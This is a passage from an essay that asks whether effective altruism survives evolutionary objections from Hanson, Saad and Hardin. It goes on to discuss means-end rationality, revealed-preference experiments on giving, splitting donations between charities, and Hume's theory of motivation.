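A stronger objection is that persuasion may only delay the decline. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson imagines someone whose actions make the color purple more popular. If the other traits that lead people to promote purple are dying out, purple will become more popular for a while and then decline with them. In the same way, giving might spread by argument for a century while people who find the arguments convincing leave fewer descendants. Giving would then decline only if openness to the arguments were largely hereditary and people who have it kept having smaller families. If the difference in family size were 1 percent, the decline would take thousands of years.

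### Hanson on maladaptive culture

Since 2024 Hanson has argued more broadly that modern culture as a whole is losing its ability to sustain itself. *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (Hanson, 2024) attributes today's rapid changes in norms mostly to cultural evolution rather than reason. In the past, he argues, there were many separate cultures, and those with harmful norms often died out through famine or conquest. Now there are few, they influence one another, and they rarely collapse, so harmful norms can last.

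Hanson's main example is falling fertility. Norms that favor long education and careers leave people with too few children to replace them, and he thinks groups like the Amish, who live apart and have large families, could eventually take over. In the summary of a post from October 2026, he warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation."

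Another of Hanson's posts, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, suggests how values drift. People inherit their most general goals from their culture and use reason to work out the details. Over the past few centuries these goals have become more abstract, which helps when the world is changing fast, because specific customs soon go out of date. But abstract goals are harder to copy, since people have to infer them from what others do, and they infer different things. The errors don't cancel out, because millions of people learn from the same films, songs and historical events. He concludes that values drift in directions that don't aid survival.

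"Help others as much as possible" is a very abstract goal, so effective altruism might be especially likely to drift. But people can learn it from a written argument instead of inferring it from films. Singer published the steps of that argument in 1972, and anyone can still read them and check whether their own version has changed.

Hanson's worry applies to much more than giving. If low fertility shows that a way of life is irrational, then a lawyer with one child who gives nothing has the same problem as a donor with one child. The prediction about the Amish assumes that they will keep having large families, and keep most of their children in the community, for centuries while the world around them changes. One reader answered Hanson's post by asking whether drift might be good. People in 1500 would have been horrified to learn that women would vote and own land, so being horrified by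 our descendants' values would not settle whether they or we are wrong.

### Saad on suicidal empathy

The marketing scholar Gad Saad published the best-known recent version of the argument about societies, *Suicidal Empathy*, in May 2026. Saad calls empathy "a noble and evolutionarily selected virtue" (quoted in d'Ancona, *Unempathetic man*), but thinks it causes trouble when people feel it too strongly or for the wrong people. He defines suicidal empathy as "the proactive will to be victimized for a supposed higher noble goal" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

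In a talk recorded as *An Evening at the Reagan Library Discussing Suicidal Empathy* (2026), Saad said that the benefits of empathy rise to a peak and then fall, and that people should calibrate it by an "evolutionary calculus." He cited his own research on gifts, in which people spent more on siblings and children than on second cousins. He also described a runaway trolley that will kill three of your children unless you divert it toward five strangers. He said evolutionary logic does not imply that you should let your children die because three is fewer than five.

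Most effective altruists would probably save their children too, and MacAskill's definition doesn't require otherwise. The donor's choice is much easier than Saad's because it sets the life of a stranger's child against $6,000, and the donor's own children are not in danger. The research on gifts shows whom people favor, but not how much they should favor them. Pope (2026), in *What 'Suicidal Empathy' gets wrong about the human person*, asks which moral standards should govern how people allocate resources, and finds that Saad's answers "badly miss the mark."

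Another critic, Valerie Stivers, an editor at the magazine UnHerd, writes that Saad never shows that empathy has become an evolutionary drawback. His evidence includes female sperm whales, which protect their young by gathering in a formation that makes them easier for whalers to kill. Stivers replies that one behavior in one species proves nothing about people. Kindness to weaker members of a group may still be a good strategy, and if people admire compassion, showing it may help someone find a mate.

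Her second point exposes a conflict between Saad and Hardin. Hardin argues that altruists die out because they make sacrifices that benefit others. Saad thinks people display empathy partly to look good, which benefits them but harms their society. If he is right, empathetic people will not leave fewer descendants than their neighbors, and any danger is to the society as a whole.

Malaria prevention is unlikely to endanger a society. If all of the $427 million that GiveWell directed in 2025 had come from the United States, it would have been about one dollar in every 70,000 that the American economy produced. Elizabeth Edwards, a behavioral researcher interviewed by The Washington Times (2026), said that no civilization in history had ended because it cared too much. This would be hard to prove, but Saad's claim that the West is dying of empathy needs at least one clear counterexample.

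Saad's central idea is more plausible than his examples of it. The Bulwark's critical article *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics* accepts that a good trait like empathy can become harmful. Oakley (2014) had already argued in *Concepts and Implications of Altruism Bias and Pathological Altruism* that researchers neglect the harm altruism can do. Saad would recognize the case of a person who lets an abusive lodger stay out of pity. But the risk of such harm is a reason to check whether help works, as the donor did by comparing charities.

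Much of Saad's book concerns immigration, which is a separate question. He argues that misplaced empathy leads Western countries to admit people whose values are hostile to their own, and that this will destroy those countries. Hardin also ends with immigration, predicting that rich countries that admit everyone will become as poor as the rest of the world. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *“Suicidal Empathy” and the False Psychology of Gad Saad* (2026) criticizes Saad for blaming compassion, diversity and immigration for an alleged decline.

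Evidence about crime, wages and how newcomers' children turn out bears on whether immigration has the effects Saad and Hardin describe, but not on whether altruism dies out. A country may also admit immigrants out of self-interest, because it needs workers. A donor can want fewer immigrants and still pay for bed nets, which protect children where they live.

### Patient altruists

Hardin, Hanson and Saad all assume that competition works against people who care about strangers. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that it need not. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both plan far ahead, both will try to survive, gain resources and defend themselves, because each needs these things to reach his goal. Since the altruist will compete for resources too, competition between them does not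 favor the egoist's values.

According to Christiano, selection favors patience. Patient investors end up with more money than impatient ones. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, and people who care how a country is governed in a hundred years will use their political power to shape that instead of to win quick victories. After a thousand years, the most influential values will be those of people who cared what the world would be like by then.

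Christiano gives two reasons why this has not happened so far. Animals, including humans, seldom plan far ahead, so selection gave them drives that led to offspring without planning. People also cannot pass on their values reliably. Children are "very lossy copies" of their parents, and a foundation's values gradually become those of the people it hires. Christiano, who works on AI safety, expected machine intelligences to remove this second limit because their makers could choose their values directly.

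A critical reply, *Should we expect the future to be good*, doubts that people with good values will have outsized influence, or that the future would go well even if they did. Patience is compatible with almost any goal. A fanatic who wants to impose one religion on the world forever may be more patient than any altruist. So Christiano gives good reason to think that competition is not bound to eliminate altruism, but much weaker reason to think that altruism will prevail.

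His argument doesn't show that the donor's kind of altruism will survive either. A donor who spends $6,000 on nets this year no longer has that money, while someone who invested it at 5 percent above inflation would have about $69,000 after fifty years. People who give now may lose influence to people who save, whether the savers are egoists or altruists.

### When dying out matters

Even if the critics are right and nobody gives to strangers in 2300, a donor who gave $6,000 a year for forty years will still have saved about forty lives.

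The principle that it is irrational to live in a way that makes the people who live that way die out also has strange results in other cases. If liars had slightly more children than honest people, the principle would imply that honesty is irrational. If people who beat their children had the largest families, it would not count beating children as irrational. And someone who speaks a dying language to her grandmother has as good a reason to do so as ever, even if she knows that nobody will speak it in a century.

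A way of giving can even disappear because it worked. Vaccinators had eradicated smallpox by 1980, so nobody pays for vaccination campaigns against it today, and those who once did would not regard that as a failure. If malaria disappears, the donor's cause will end in the same way.

The argument is much stronger against someone who aims to do as much good as possible over the long run, since a way of giving that left no givers in 2300 could be a bad way to achieve that. Christiano thinks altruists could produce most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources. If he is right, it is very important that they keep that 1 percent.

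Taking the argument seriously would change how such a person gives. Someone who earns $60,000 and gives away half saves about five lives a year on GiveWell's averages. If living on the rest looks so grim that it puts everyone else off, the total stays at five. If the same person gives a tenth and persuades five friends with similar incomes to do the same, the group saves about six lives a year, and the friends may persuade others. A long-run altruist may also do well to invest part of the money or to have children and teach them to give.

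## What rationality requires of the means to an end

An altruist deciding whether to give now, invest, or raise generous children is choosing between means. Supporters who answer the evolutionary objection by saying that rationality concerns means and not ends therefore need an account of what it requires of means. Philosophers and economists have each developed one. Neither account implies that anyone should become an altruist or stop being one.

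### Intending an end but not the means

Suppose the donor intends to give $6,000 to malaria prevention this year and knows from experience that this will happen only through a monthly bank payment, since money left in the account gets spent. Yet the donor does not intend to set up the payment. Something has gone wrong, whatever one thinks of malaria charities, and philosophers call it means-end incoherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are means-end incoherent if they intend an end, believe they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, and do not intend that means.

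Many failures that look similar don't meet this definition. Wanting something is different from intending it. In another encyclopedia entry, *Instrumental Rationality*, Way describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film. This person will fail to take the means to satisfy one of these desires, and that isn't irrational. So a neighbor who would be glad to see malaria disappear, but has no plan to do anything about it, is not incoherent for giving nothing.

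The means must also be necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska doesn't have to intend to fly there if they could go by ship. And it must be necessary to intend the means now. A new doctoral student can intend to earn the degree without yet intending to submit the final paperwork.

### Narrow and wide scope

It is harder to say what the incoherent donor ought to do. The obvious rule is that if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary for it, you ought to take the means. Philosophers call this the narrow-scope reading because the "ought" applies only to taking the means. Way objects that it lets people create obligations merely by forming intentions. A student who intends to pass a class and believes that cheating on the exam is the only way to do it would then be obligated to cheat.

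On the wide-scope reading, the "ought" applies to the whole combination. People ought not to intend an end, believe a means is necessary, and fail to intend the means, all at once. The student can comply by cheating, but also by giving up on passing or by finding out that honest work would be enough. For the donor, the two readings compare as follows:

| What the donor does | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
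|---|---|---|
| Sets up the payment | Complies | Complies |
| Gives up the plan to donate | The rule no longer applies | Complies |
| Stops believing the payment is necessary | The rule no longer applies | Complies |
| Changes nothing | Violates the rule | Violates the rule |

On either reading, a donor who stops caring about malaria and keeps the money is coherent. Coherence never requires anyone to adopt, keep or give up an altruistic end, so a critic who thinks the donor should spend the money on family needs some other standard.

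The wide-scope reading also has difficulties. It treats all ways of becoming coherent as equally good, but a donor who decides without evidence that the money will still be there in December seems less rational than one who sets up the payment. Some ends may also be impossible to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a ruler who cannot stop intending to stay in power or believing that this requires killing a rival. The ruler can become coherent only by intending the killing, so it seems to follow that the ruler ought to intend it. Defenders reply that the reason to be coherent disappears when someone can no longer revise the end, or that an obligation does not always extend to whatever one must do to fulfill it.

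Some philosophers prefer a different rule, that people ought to take the necessary means to ends they ought to pursue. Under this rule, the student has no obligation to cheat, and the donor is obliged to set up the payment only if Singer or someone else can show that the donor ought to help. But the rule leaves out ends that are worthwhile but optional. Way imagines someone who could equally well go to the beach or the mountains. Once they have chosen the beach, they would be irrational not to take the means of getting there, even though they didn't have to go. Effective altruists who see giving as an opportunity rather than a duty are in the same position.

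### Coherence and good reasons

A person can be coherent and still have no good reason for what they do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin. Pouring it into the tonic is coherent, but there is no good reason to drink the result. Similarly, a donor who unknowingly sends $6,000 to a charity whose staff steal the money is coherent, but no child is better off. The encyclopedia also describes a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and presses the button he knows will start it. He is as coherent as any donor, so showing that a donor is coherent does little to recommend the donor's way of life.

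Some philosophers doubt that people have any reason to be coherent as such. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that having an end does not in itself give anyone a reason to take the means, since a would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to buy poison by making murder his goal. Yet Raz agrees that something is wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer for it, and has no intention of ever making one. He thinks the fault is in how she functions as an agent, and calls it "an executive defect," a limit on her ability to carry out what she sets out to do.

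The defect can have good results, as when a murderer never gets around to buying the poison. It also gives the woman no reason to make an offer or to abandon the purchase. Raz compares her with someone who discovers that two of their beliefs contradict each other. The contradiction shows that one belief is false, but not which one, so it alone is no reason to drop either.

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, asks what reason anyone has to be coherent on a particular occasion. A donor can become coherent by dropping a good plan as easily as by carrying it out, so doing so may not bring people closer to doing what they have reason to do. Kolodny also explains why we feel bound to be coherent. A friend who calls the donor irrational for not setting up the payment is pointing out what the donor already believes, that there is good reason to set it up. That reason, if it exists, comes from the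 children, and if it doesn't exist, the donor only seemed to be required to set up the payment. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of Kolodny's doubts.

Others think people do have a reason to be coherent. Michael Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, which is worth doing for its own sake. Way points to the attention people waste by keeping an intention they do nothing to carry out. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that coherence is part of functioning well but thinks this does not fully explain its authority. One case seems to count against Kolodny. A woman knows she ought to drop her plan to kill her boss, but she decides to poison the office coffee because she thinks the plan requires it. She acts against her own judgment about her reasons, yet she seems to satisfy some requirement by intending the means to her end.

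Raz and Kolodny's doubts also weaken the idea that reason governs means but not ends. In a passage quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Instrumental Rationality* (2007), Raz compares two teachers. One believes she ought to care how well she teaches but doesn't care. The other does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but doesn't write them. Raz thinks they show the same weakness, the first about an end and the second about a means. If so, a neighbor who believes he ought to care about children in Borno but doesn't care has the same fault as a donor who never sets up the payment. A neighbor without that belief doesn't have this fault, though his ends might be open to criticism in some other way.

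### Consistent givers

Economists, by contrast, usually call people rational if their choices are consistent, so that a single ranking of the possible outcomes could have produced all of them. It doesn't matter which outcome ranks highest. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people are consistent when they give money away.

The participants were 176 students from economics courses. Most made eight decisions about dividing tokens with an anonymous fellow student, and the rest made 11. In one decision a student had 40 tokens, each worth one point if kept and three points if passed on. Giving the other student a point meant giving up a third of a point, so the price of giving was one third. Across the decisions this price ranged from a quarter to four. The researchers then picked one decision at random and carried it out, at 10 cents a point.

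Someone who chooses one outcome when another was available reveals a preference for the one they chose. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that they prefer A to B, they never choose B when they could have had A with something left over.

Suppose a student divides 60 tokens, worth one point to either person, by keeping 10 and passing 50. With the 40 tokens described above, she keeps 38 and passes two, which gives the other person six points. In the first decision, she could have had 38 points for herself and six for the other person, with 16 tokens left over, but she chose 10 and 50. In the second, she could have had 10 and 50 for about 27 tokens, but she chose 38 and six. She passed more tokens when each one was worth less to the other person, and no single ranking of outcomes could explain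 both choices.

Hardly any students chose like this. Eighteen violated at least one of the three axioms that Andreoni and Miller tested, but only three did so seriously, so over 98 percent were consistent or very nearly so. Students were unlikely to pass the test by chance. When the researchers had a computer choose at random, 78 percent of the simulated students violated the axioms over eight decisions, and 95 percent did over 11.

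The students ranked the outcomes very differently. Forty, or 23 percent, always kept as much as they could. Another 25 always made the two payoffs equal. Eleven gave the tokens to whichever person would earn more from them, which is close to the impartial view that effective altruists take. When tokens were worth the same to both people, students gave away 23 percent on average. They gave more when giving cost them less. Eckel (2021), reviewing the experiment in *Giving according to GARP*, says that people respond to the price of giving much as shoppers respond to prices.

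Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational." It is rational in their sense, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that giving money away must be a lapse or a confusion. But the 40 selfish students passed the same test. In an extra part of the experiment, 34 students could reduce both people's earnings by lowering the value of a point, and eight of them did, mostly when the other person stood to get more. Four of these eight spiteful students still made choices that fit a consistent ranking. The test therefore cannot show that altruism is a better preference than selfishness or spite.

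It also cannot show why people gave. A student who wanted to look fair to the researchers could be just as consistent as one who cared about the recipient. Andreoni and Miller mention two other experiments with stricter secrecy in which people gave away only 9 and 15 percent, so some of the giving may have been meant to look fair. The stakes were also small, and the recipient was a fellow student in the same room, not a child in Borno.

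### What "effective" adds

Means-end coherence does not by itself require the donor to look for the best charity. A donor who intends only to help protect some children from malaria can choose either bed nets or preventive medicine, since both would do so and neither is necessary. Way similarly notes that flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but that someone who takes a slower route to see friends may be choosing rationally.

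An effective altruist has a more specific end. If the donor wants the $6,000 to do the most good possible and believes that medicine does the most good per dollar, then giving to medicine is the only way to achieve this. Knowingly giving to nets instead is incoherent in the strict sense, and would be just as incoherent if the gift were only $200. The word "effective" therefore makes the choice of charity a matter of necessary means rather than taste. This requirement depends on the end, so a person with a different end can ignore it without being irrational.

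### One charity or several

Landsburg (1997) argues in *Giving your all* that a small donor who cares only about the recipients should give everything to one charity, a conclusion that would surprise most donors.

The argument needs only a little mathematics. Let G₁ be the good that one more dollar does at one charity and G₂ the good it does at another. A donor who gives x dollars to the first and y to the second adds about

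xG₁ + yG₂

to the good the charities do, as long as the gifts are too small to change G₁ and G₂. If G₁ is greater than G₂, every dollar moved from the second charity to the first adds to the total, so the best split is no split.

By GiveWell's averages of $4,000 per life saved for medicine and $5,500 for nets, the donor's $6,000 a year would save 1.5 lives annually if it all went to medicine and 1.3 if split equally. Over forty years, splitting it would mean about eight more deaths.

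The condition about small gifts holds easily here. Suppose another $50 million would raise the cost of saving a life through medicine from $4,000 to $5,500. The donor's whole gift would then raise it by about 18 cents. An investor spreads money around to protect the one household that depends on it. The donor doesn't have this reason to spread gifts around, because no child the donor saves benefits from the donor's having also saved others in a different way.

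Landsburg also offers a thought experiment in which you plan to give to CARE, an aid agency, today and to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. You then learn that a stranger is giving the same amount to CARE. You would hardly give to the cancer society today instead. But if the stranger's gift is no reason to switch charities, your own gift today is no reason to switch tomorrow.

The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* lists exceptions, including very large donors and very small charities. A funder with billions of dollars will raise the cost of saving a life wherever it gives, so it eventually has to move on to the next-best charity. Even a small donor might pay a membership fee to a second organization whose political influence depends on its number of members.

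Uncertainty about which charity is better is not in itself a reason to split a donation between them. GiveWell's estimates are rough, and nets may do more good per dollar than medicine. But if the first dollar is expected to do more good when spent on medicine, so is the last.

This assumes that the donor should maximize expected good, which means adding up the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*, thinks rationality also permits people to give extra weight to the worse possibilities. In Buchak's example you have $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good, depending on how well the charity works. Suppose that each charity has an even chance of being the better kind, independently of the other:

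| Gift | Good done, with its probability | Expected good | Value to a cautious donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to one charity | 2 (½) or 4 (½) | 3 | 2.5 |
| $100 to each | 2 (¼), 3 (½) or 4 (¼) | 3 | 2.625 |

The last column adds each possible gain, weighted by the square of its probability, to the two units that are certain. Giving to a single charity offers two further units with probability ½, which count for 2 × ¼, or 0.5. Splitting offers one further unit with probability ¾ and another with probability ¼, which count for 9/16 and 1/16, or 0.625 together. So a cautious donor prefers to split, and would do so even if one charity were slightly worse than the other.

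Buchak finds a similar effect when people don't know the probabilities. Suppose exactly one of the charities is the better kind, and the chance that it is the first could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. Giving $200 to the first then has an expected value between 2.4 and 3.6, while splitting the money gives exactly 3. People who dislike not knowing the odds may therefore prefer to split it.

These results hold only if nothing else is uncertain, and Buchak describes several cases where a cautious donor should not split. For example, if other people are giving at least $200 more to the first charity than to the second, the donor should hedge on everyone's behalf by giving all $200 to the second. The donor in our example is one of many who give to malaria prevention, so dividing $6,000 does very little to reduce the risk that the joint effort goes badly.

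The rest of the disagreement is about whether people should be cautious on behalf of others. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity*, thinks people may be cautious when choosing for themselves but should maximize expected welfare when choosing for others. Snowden adds that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grant-making institutions. The Ethical Economist, a blog, argues that some donors who split their donations mainly want to be sure that they themselves made a difference.

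Wanting to be sure of having saved somebody differs from wanting to do the most good. Suppose it is equally likely that 100 or 101 children in a village will survive the year. One program would save one more child in either case, so 101 or 102 would survive. Another would save two if only 100 would otherwise survive and none if 101 would, so 102 or 101 would survive. Under both programs, 101 and 102 survivors are equally likely. A donor who insists on the first program to be sure of having saved somebody is pursuing something besides the children's survival.

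### Mistaken means or another end

Landsburg concludes more bluntly that people who split their giving care more about their own satisfaction than about the recipients. *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) objects that someone who gives to one charity has judged it worthy, but not necessarily the worthiest, and can also care about the people another charity helps. This is right about many donors. A woman may want to do something for cancer patients and something for hungry children, and if these are separate ends, giving to both is a sensible way to pursue them. But the objection doesn't justify splitting for someone whose only end is to do the most good.

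Many donors may also want the experience of giving. The economist James Andreoni described this in 1990 as giving for a "warm glow." In his theory, donors' satisfaction depends on what they have left for themselves, on the total that everyone gives to the cause, and on the size of their own gift. Someone who cared only about the total would be just as pleased if a stranger gave the $6,000, but a donor who gives for the warm glow also cares that the gift is their own. Anti-Dismal's *Why people give* (2008) illustrates the idea with people who give to save the kiwi and also enjoy being the kind of person who helps to save it.

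Anti-Dismal also describes a fundraising appeal in which offering a larger match for donations did not make people give more. This is surprising, because a larger match makes it cheaper to do a given amount of good. Donors who wanted a warm glow might well ignore the match, since their own gift stays the same. But the donor in our example, who has decided to give a tenth of income whatever it buys, might ignore it too, so the result does not prove that the donors wanted the glow.

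In a paper on how donors allocate gifts, Null notes that both warm glow and risk aversion can lead people to give inefficiently, because both make them consider something besides the good another dollar does. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in a post at Econlib (2008) that warm glow should not have this effect on well-informed donors. People who give to feel better about themselves feel better only because they believe the gift makes the world better. If their beliefs are accurate, a more effective gift should please them more, so even self-regarding donors have a reason to find out what works.

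Caplan's argument holds only if the glow grows with the good done. There is evidence that most donors don't look for information about effectiveness and don't act on it much, which suggests that the glow often doesn't grow in this way. People may get it simply from giving, in which case a small gift to an ineffective charity is an efficient way to get it.

So whether ineffective giving is irrational depends on the giver. Suppose four people each give $1,000 to the same cancer charity, which saves far fewer lives per dollar than malaria prevention:

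- Anna wants to save as many lives as possible and wrongly believes that the charity does this. She is coherent but mistaken, and if she could easily have checked, she was careless about her means.
- Ben has the same aim and knows that malaria prevention would save more lives, but never gets around to changing his payment. He is incoherent.
- Carla's mother died of cancer, and she wants to fight the disease that killed her. Malaria nets would do nothing for this end.
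- David wants to feel like a generous person, and the gift succeeds.

If they learn how the charities compare, only Anna is certain to want to change what she does. Carla might still want to know which cancer charity achieves the most. One could criticize David morally for caring more about how he feels than about whether anyone lives, but he has made no mistake about means.

### Whether clear thinking leads to altruism

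Members of an online community devoted to improving human reasoning have argued about whether becoming more rational makes people effective altruists. In a 2013 survey of the community, 28.6 percent of respondents said they were effective altruists, a far higher share than in the general population. But the community and the effective altruism movement developed together and share many members, and many people first heard of effective altruism through the community, so the figure is weak evidence about whether better reasoning leads people to effective altruism.

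One participant divided the claim into three parts: more rational people might choose charities by their expected results, succeed more often in whatever altruistic projects they take on, or come to care more about helping. The second is true by definition if being rational means taking good means to one's ends. Effective altruists' above-average performance on reasoning problems, and the link between reasoning ability and choosing effective charities, fit the first. The real dispute is about whether more rational people come to care more about helping.

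Some people think reasoning strengthens altruism because it makes excuses harder to believe. A clear thinker who agrees that the man must save the drowning child will struggle to explain why a child in Borno is different. But noticing that two beliefs conflict does not determine which one to change, just as noticing that a plan is incoherent does not determine whether to keep the end. A careful thinker could decide to give more or decide that nearness matters after all.

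Another participant objected that rationality and values are independent, and imagined someone who cares more about paintings than about dying children. This person thinks £550,000 is a fair price for keeping a mediocre picture in a British museum, and wants the money to keep as many pictures there as possible. By the standards of coherence and consistency, the art lover is as rational as the donor. MacAskill's definition measures good by wellbeing, so it would not count the art lover as an effective altruist, but this doesn't show that the art lover reasons badly.

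A third suggested that both movements attract people who act on whatever conclusions they reach instead of keeping those conclusions separate from everyday life. Someone replied that the same trait, applied to religious ideas, produces fanatics.

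## Whether reason alone can move someone to give

Suppose the donor is one of the people who say that an argument made them altruists. The donor read Singer's essay, agreed that one must save a drowning child, could find no good reason to treat a child in Borno differently, and began giving $500 a month to malaria prevention. Reasoning seems to have given the donor a new goal.

Hume thought reason alone could not move someone to give. If he was right, the donor must already have had a desire that giving serves, and a defender of the motive version will suspect it was a desire for admiration or for relief from guilt. If he was wrong, people can reason their way to goals that none of their evolved desires would have given them, and we learn less about what people can want from knowing which feelings selection favored.

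### Hume on reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. One is about how ideas are related, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes to find out how much will settle the debt, but the sum doesn't make him want to settle it. The other is about causes and effects, and it matters to people only if they already care about the cause or the effect. Someone who didn't care about malaria at all could learn that bed nets prevent it and do nothing.

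So reasoning directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Hume infers that reasoning can't resist an impulse either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. This is the point of his remark that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

Hume adds that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything, so they can't be true or false and can't contradict reason. He says his anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his height does. This claim is hard to accept, since people are usually angry about something, but the argument about impulses doesn't depend on it.

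According to Hume, we can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work, and even then the mistake is in the belief. He says it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger slight discomfort, or to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

Hume also explains why people think reason moves them. Calm passions, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, often produce so little emotion that people know them mainly by their effects. Reasoning feels calm too, so people mistake these passions for reason. A donor who feels no pity when the $500 leaves the bank each month may still be acting on benevolence.

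### Love of mankind and sympathy

Another section of the *Treatise*, *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, seems to support the motive version. Hume asks why anyone repays a loan when keeping the money would be more profitable. It can't be for the good of mankind, he answers, because nobody has such a passion as "the love of mankind, merely as such," apart from someone's personal qualities, services or connection to oneself. If people loved everyone in this way, he argues, they would respond more strongly to good qualities in others than to equally bad ones, and experience shows that they don't. An Englishman in Italy is glad to meet another Englishman, but only because of what they have in common. A man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins, and his cousins more than strangers, which is also the order Hamilton's rule gives.

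But Hume also says that the happiness or misery of any human being, or any other creature that can feel, affects us to some extent when we see it up close or imagine it vividly. He calls this sympathy. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he explains that we see the signs of a feeling in someone's voice and gestures, form a lively idea of it, and begin to feel it ourselves. He says that if he were at a serious operation, watching the surgeon lay out bandages and heat the irons would fill him with pity and terror even before it began.

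Sympathy is stronger for people nearby, which makes it a poor basis for judging others. So people correct for distance, as they do when they look at things. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a hard-working servant may inspire more affection than Brutus, the Roman who helped kill Caesar, but people don't think the servant is more admirable. They judge both from what Hume calls a general point of view, partly because they could hardly talk to one another if everyone judged only from their own position.

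Taking this point of view changes people's judgments more than their feelings. "'Tis seldom men heartily love what lies at a distance from them," Hume writes, and people often say that reason requires impartial conduct they can't bring themselves to practice. He would therefore expect many readers to agree with Singer and few to give much, which is roughly what happens. He would have disagreed with Singer in part, because he thought people's ordinary duties also put children before cousins and cousins before strangers. But he thought a rich man was obliged to share some of what he didn't need with people in want.

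Hume denies that anyone loves mankind as such. This is a narrower claim than the motive version's second premise, that nobody really wants the good of distant strangers for its own sake. Someone can want children in Borno to survive without loving all of humanity. Hume describes a man who relieves the distressed and is generous "even to the greatest strangers," and says the man acts from humanity.

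### Sinhababu's two theses

Philosophers call the modern form of Hume's view the Humean theory of motivation. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides it into two theses:

- The action thesis: nobody acts without a desire, and a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it is enough to produce action.
- The reasoning thesis: reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire they already have.

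A person could accept the action thesis and still think that Singer's argument gave the donor a new desire, which led to the payments. The reasoning thesis rules this out. Sinhababu thinks Humeans need both theses, because if reasoning could create desires from nothing, reason would be the master of the passions, not their slave. He thinks the theses are true of human beings, but not of every possible mind.

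The theory would be empty if "desire" just meant whatever makes people act. Sinhababu avoids this by describing what else desires do. They draw attention to things connected with their object, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the pie and not the grain of the table. They cause pleasure when their object becomes more likely and displeasure when it becomes less likely. Some are positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, and others are aversions, which bring relief or anxiety.

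Vivid images also strengthen desires. In Hume's example, the Athenian leader Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks. The Athenians let one trusted man hear it, and he told them that it would be very profitable but unjust. They voted it down unanimously. Hume doubted that this showed a great love of justice, because they had heard only the general word "profitable." Sinhababu adds that they might well have voted differently if they had imagined ruling the sea.

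### Beliefs, desires and a shopping list

Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) gives the best-known modern argument for the action thesis. The argument depends on direction of fit, which philosophers often explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

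Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, restates the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Anyone who acts on a motive has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state of mind that the world should fit. If the world doesn't fit it, that is a reason to change the world.
3. Beliefs should fit the world. If a belief doesn't fit the world, that is a reason to change the belief.
4. So having a belief is never the same as having a goal.
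5. Desires are the only states of mind that the world should fit.
6. So every motive includes a desire.

A donor who learns that their estimate of malaria deaths is wrong would give up that belief. But a donor who wants children not to die of malaria still wants this after learning that they do, and the desire leads the donor to do something about it.

One difficulty is defining "fit" without a metaphor. In a 1994 book, Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, while a desire tends to last and to make the person change things. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, ask what Smith means by a perception. If having one includes believing what one perceives, Smith has explained belief in terms of belief. If a perception is only an appearance, a contrary one often leaves the belief in place. A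 driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes that the road is dry.

Sobel and Copp also give cases that Smith's definition gets wrong. Nicole believes in God, admits that the evil in the world makes it look as though there is no God, and goes on believing. By Smith's definition, she only wishes that God existed. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing, then supports another team. By the same definition, she never wanted them to win and only believed that they would. These cases show that Smith's definition needs repair, but they don't show that a belief can move anyone by itself. Other philosophers have tried to distinguish beliefs from desires by their roles in inference, which may avoid these problems.

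Step 5 is open to a different objection. Some philosophers think moral judgments are "besires," states that are beliefs and desires at once. If the judgment that one must help is a besire, it could move the donor without any separate desire. Smith replied that besires are incoherent, because the same state would have to both disappear and persist when the facts were against it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, points out that this confuses what is believed with what is desired. Someone who judges that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not to make racism wrong. Similarly, the donor could judge that it is wrong to let children die for lack of a net, and in the same state of mind want fewer children to die. This is coherent, so Smith has to argue instead that besires explain nothing that an ordinary belief and desire can't.

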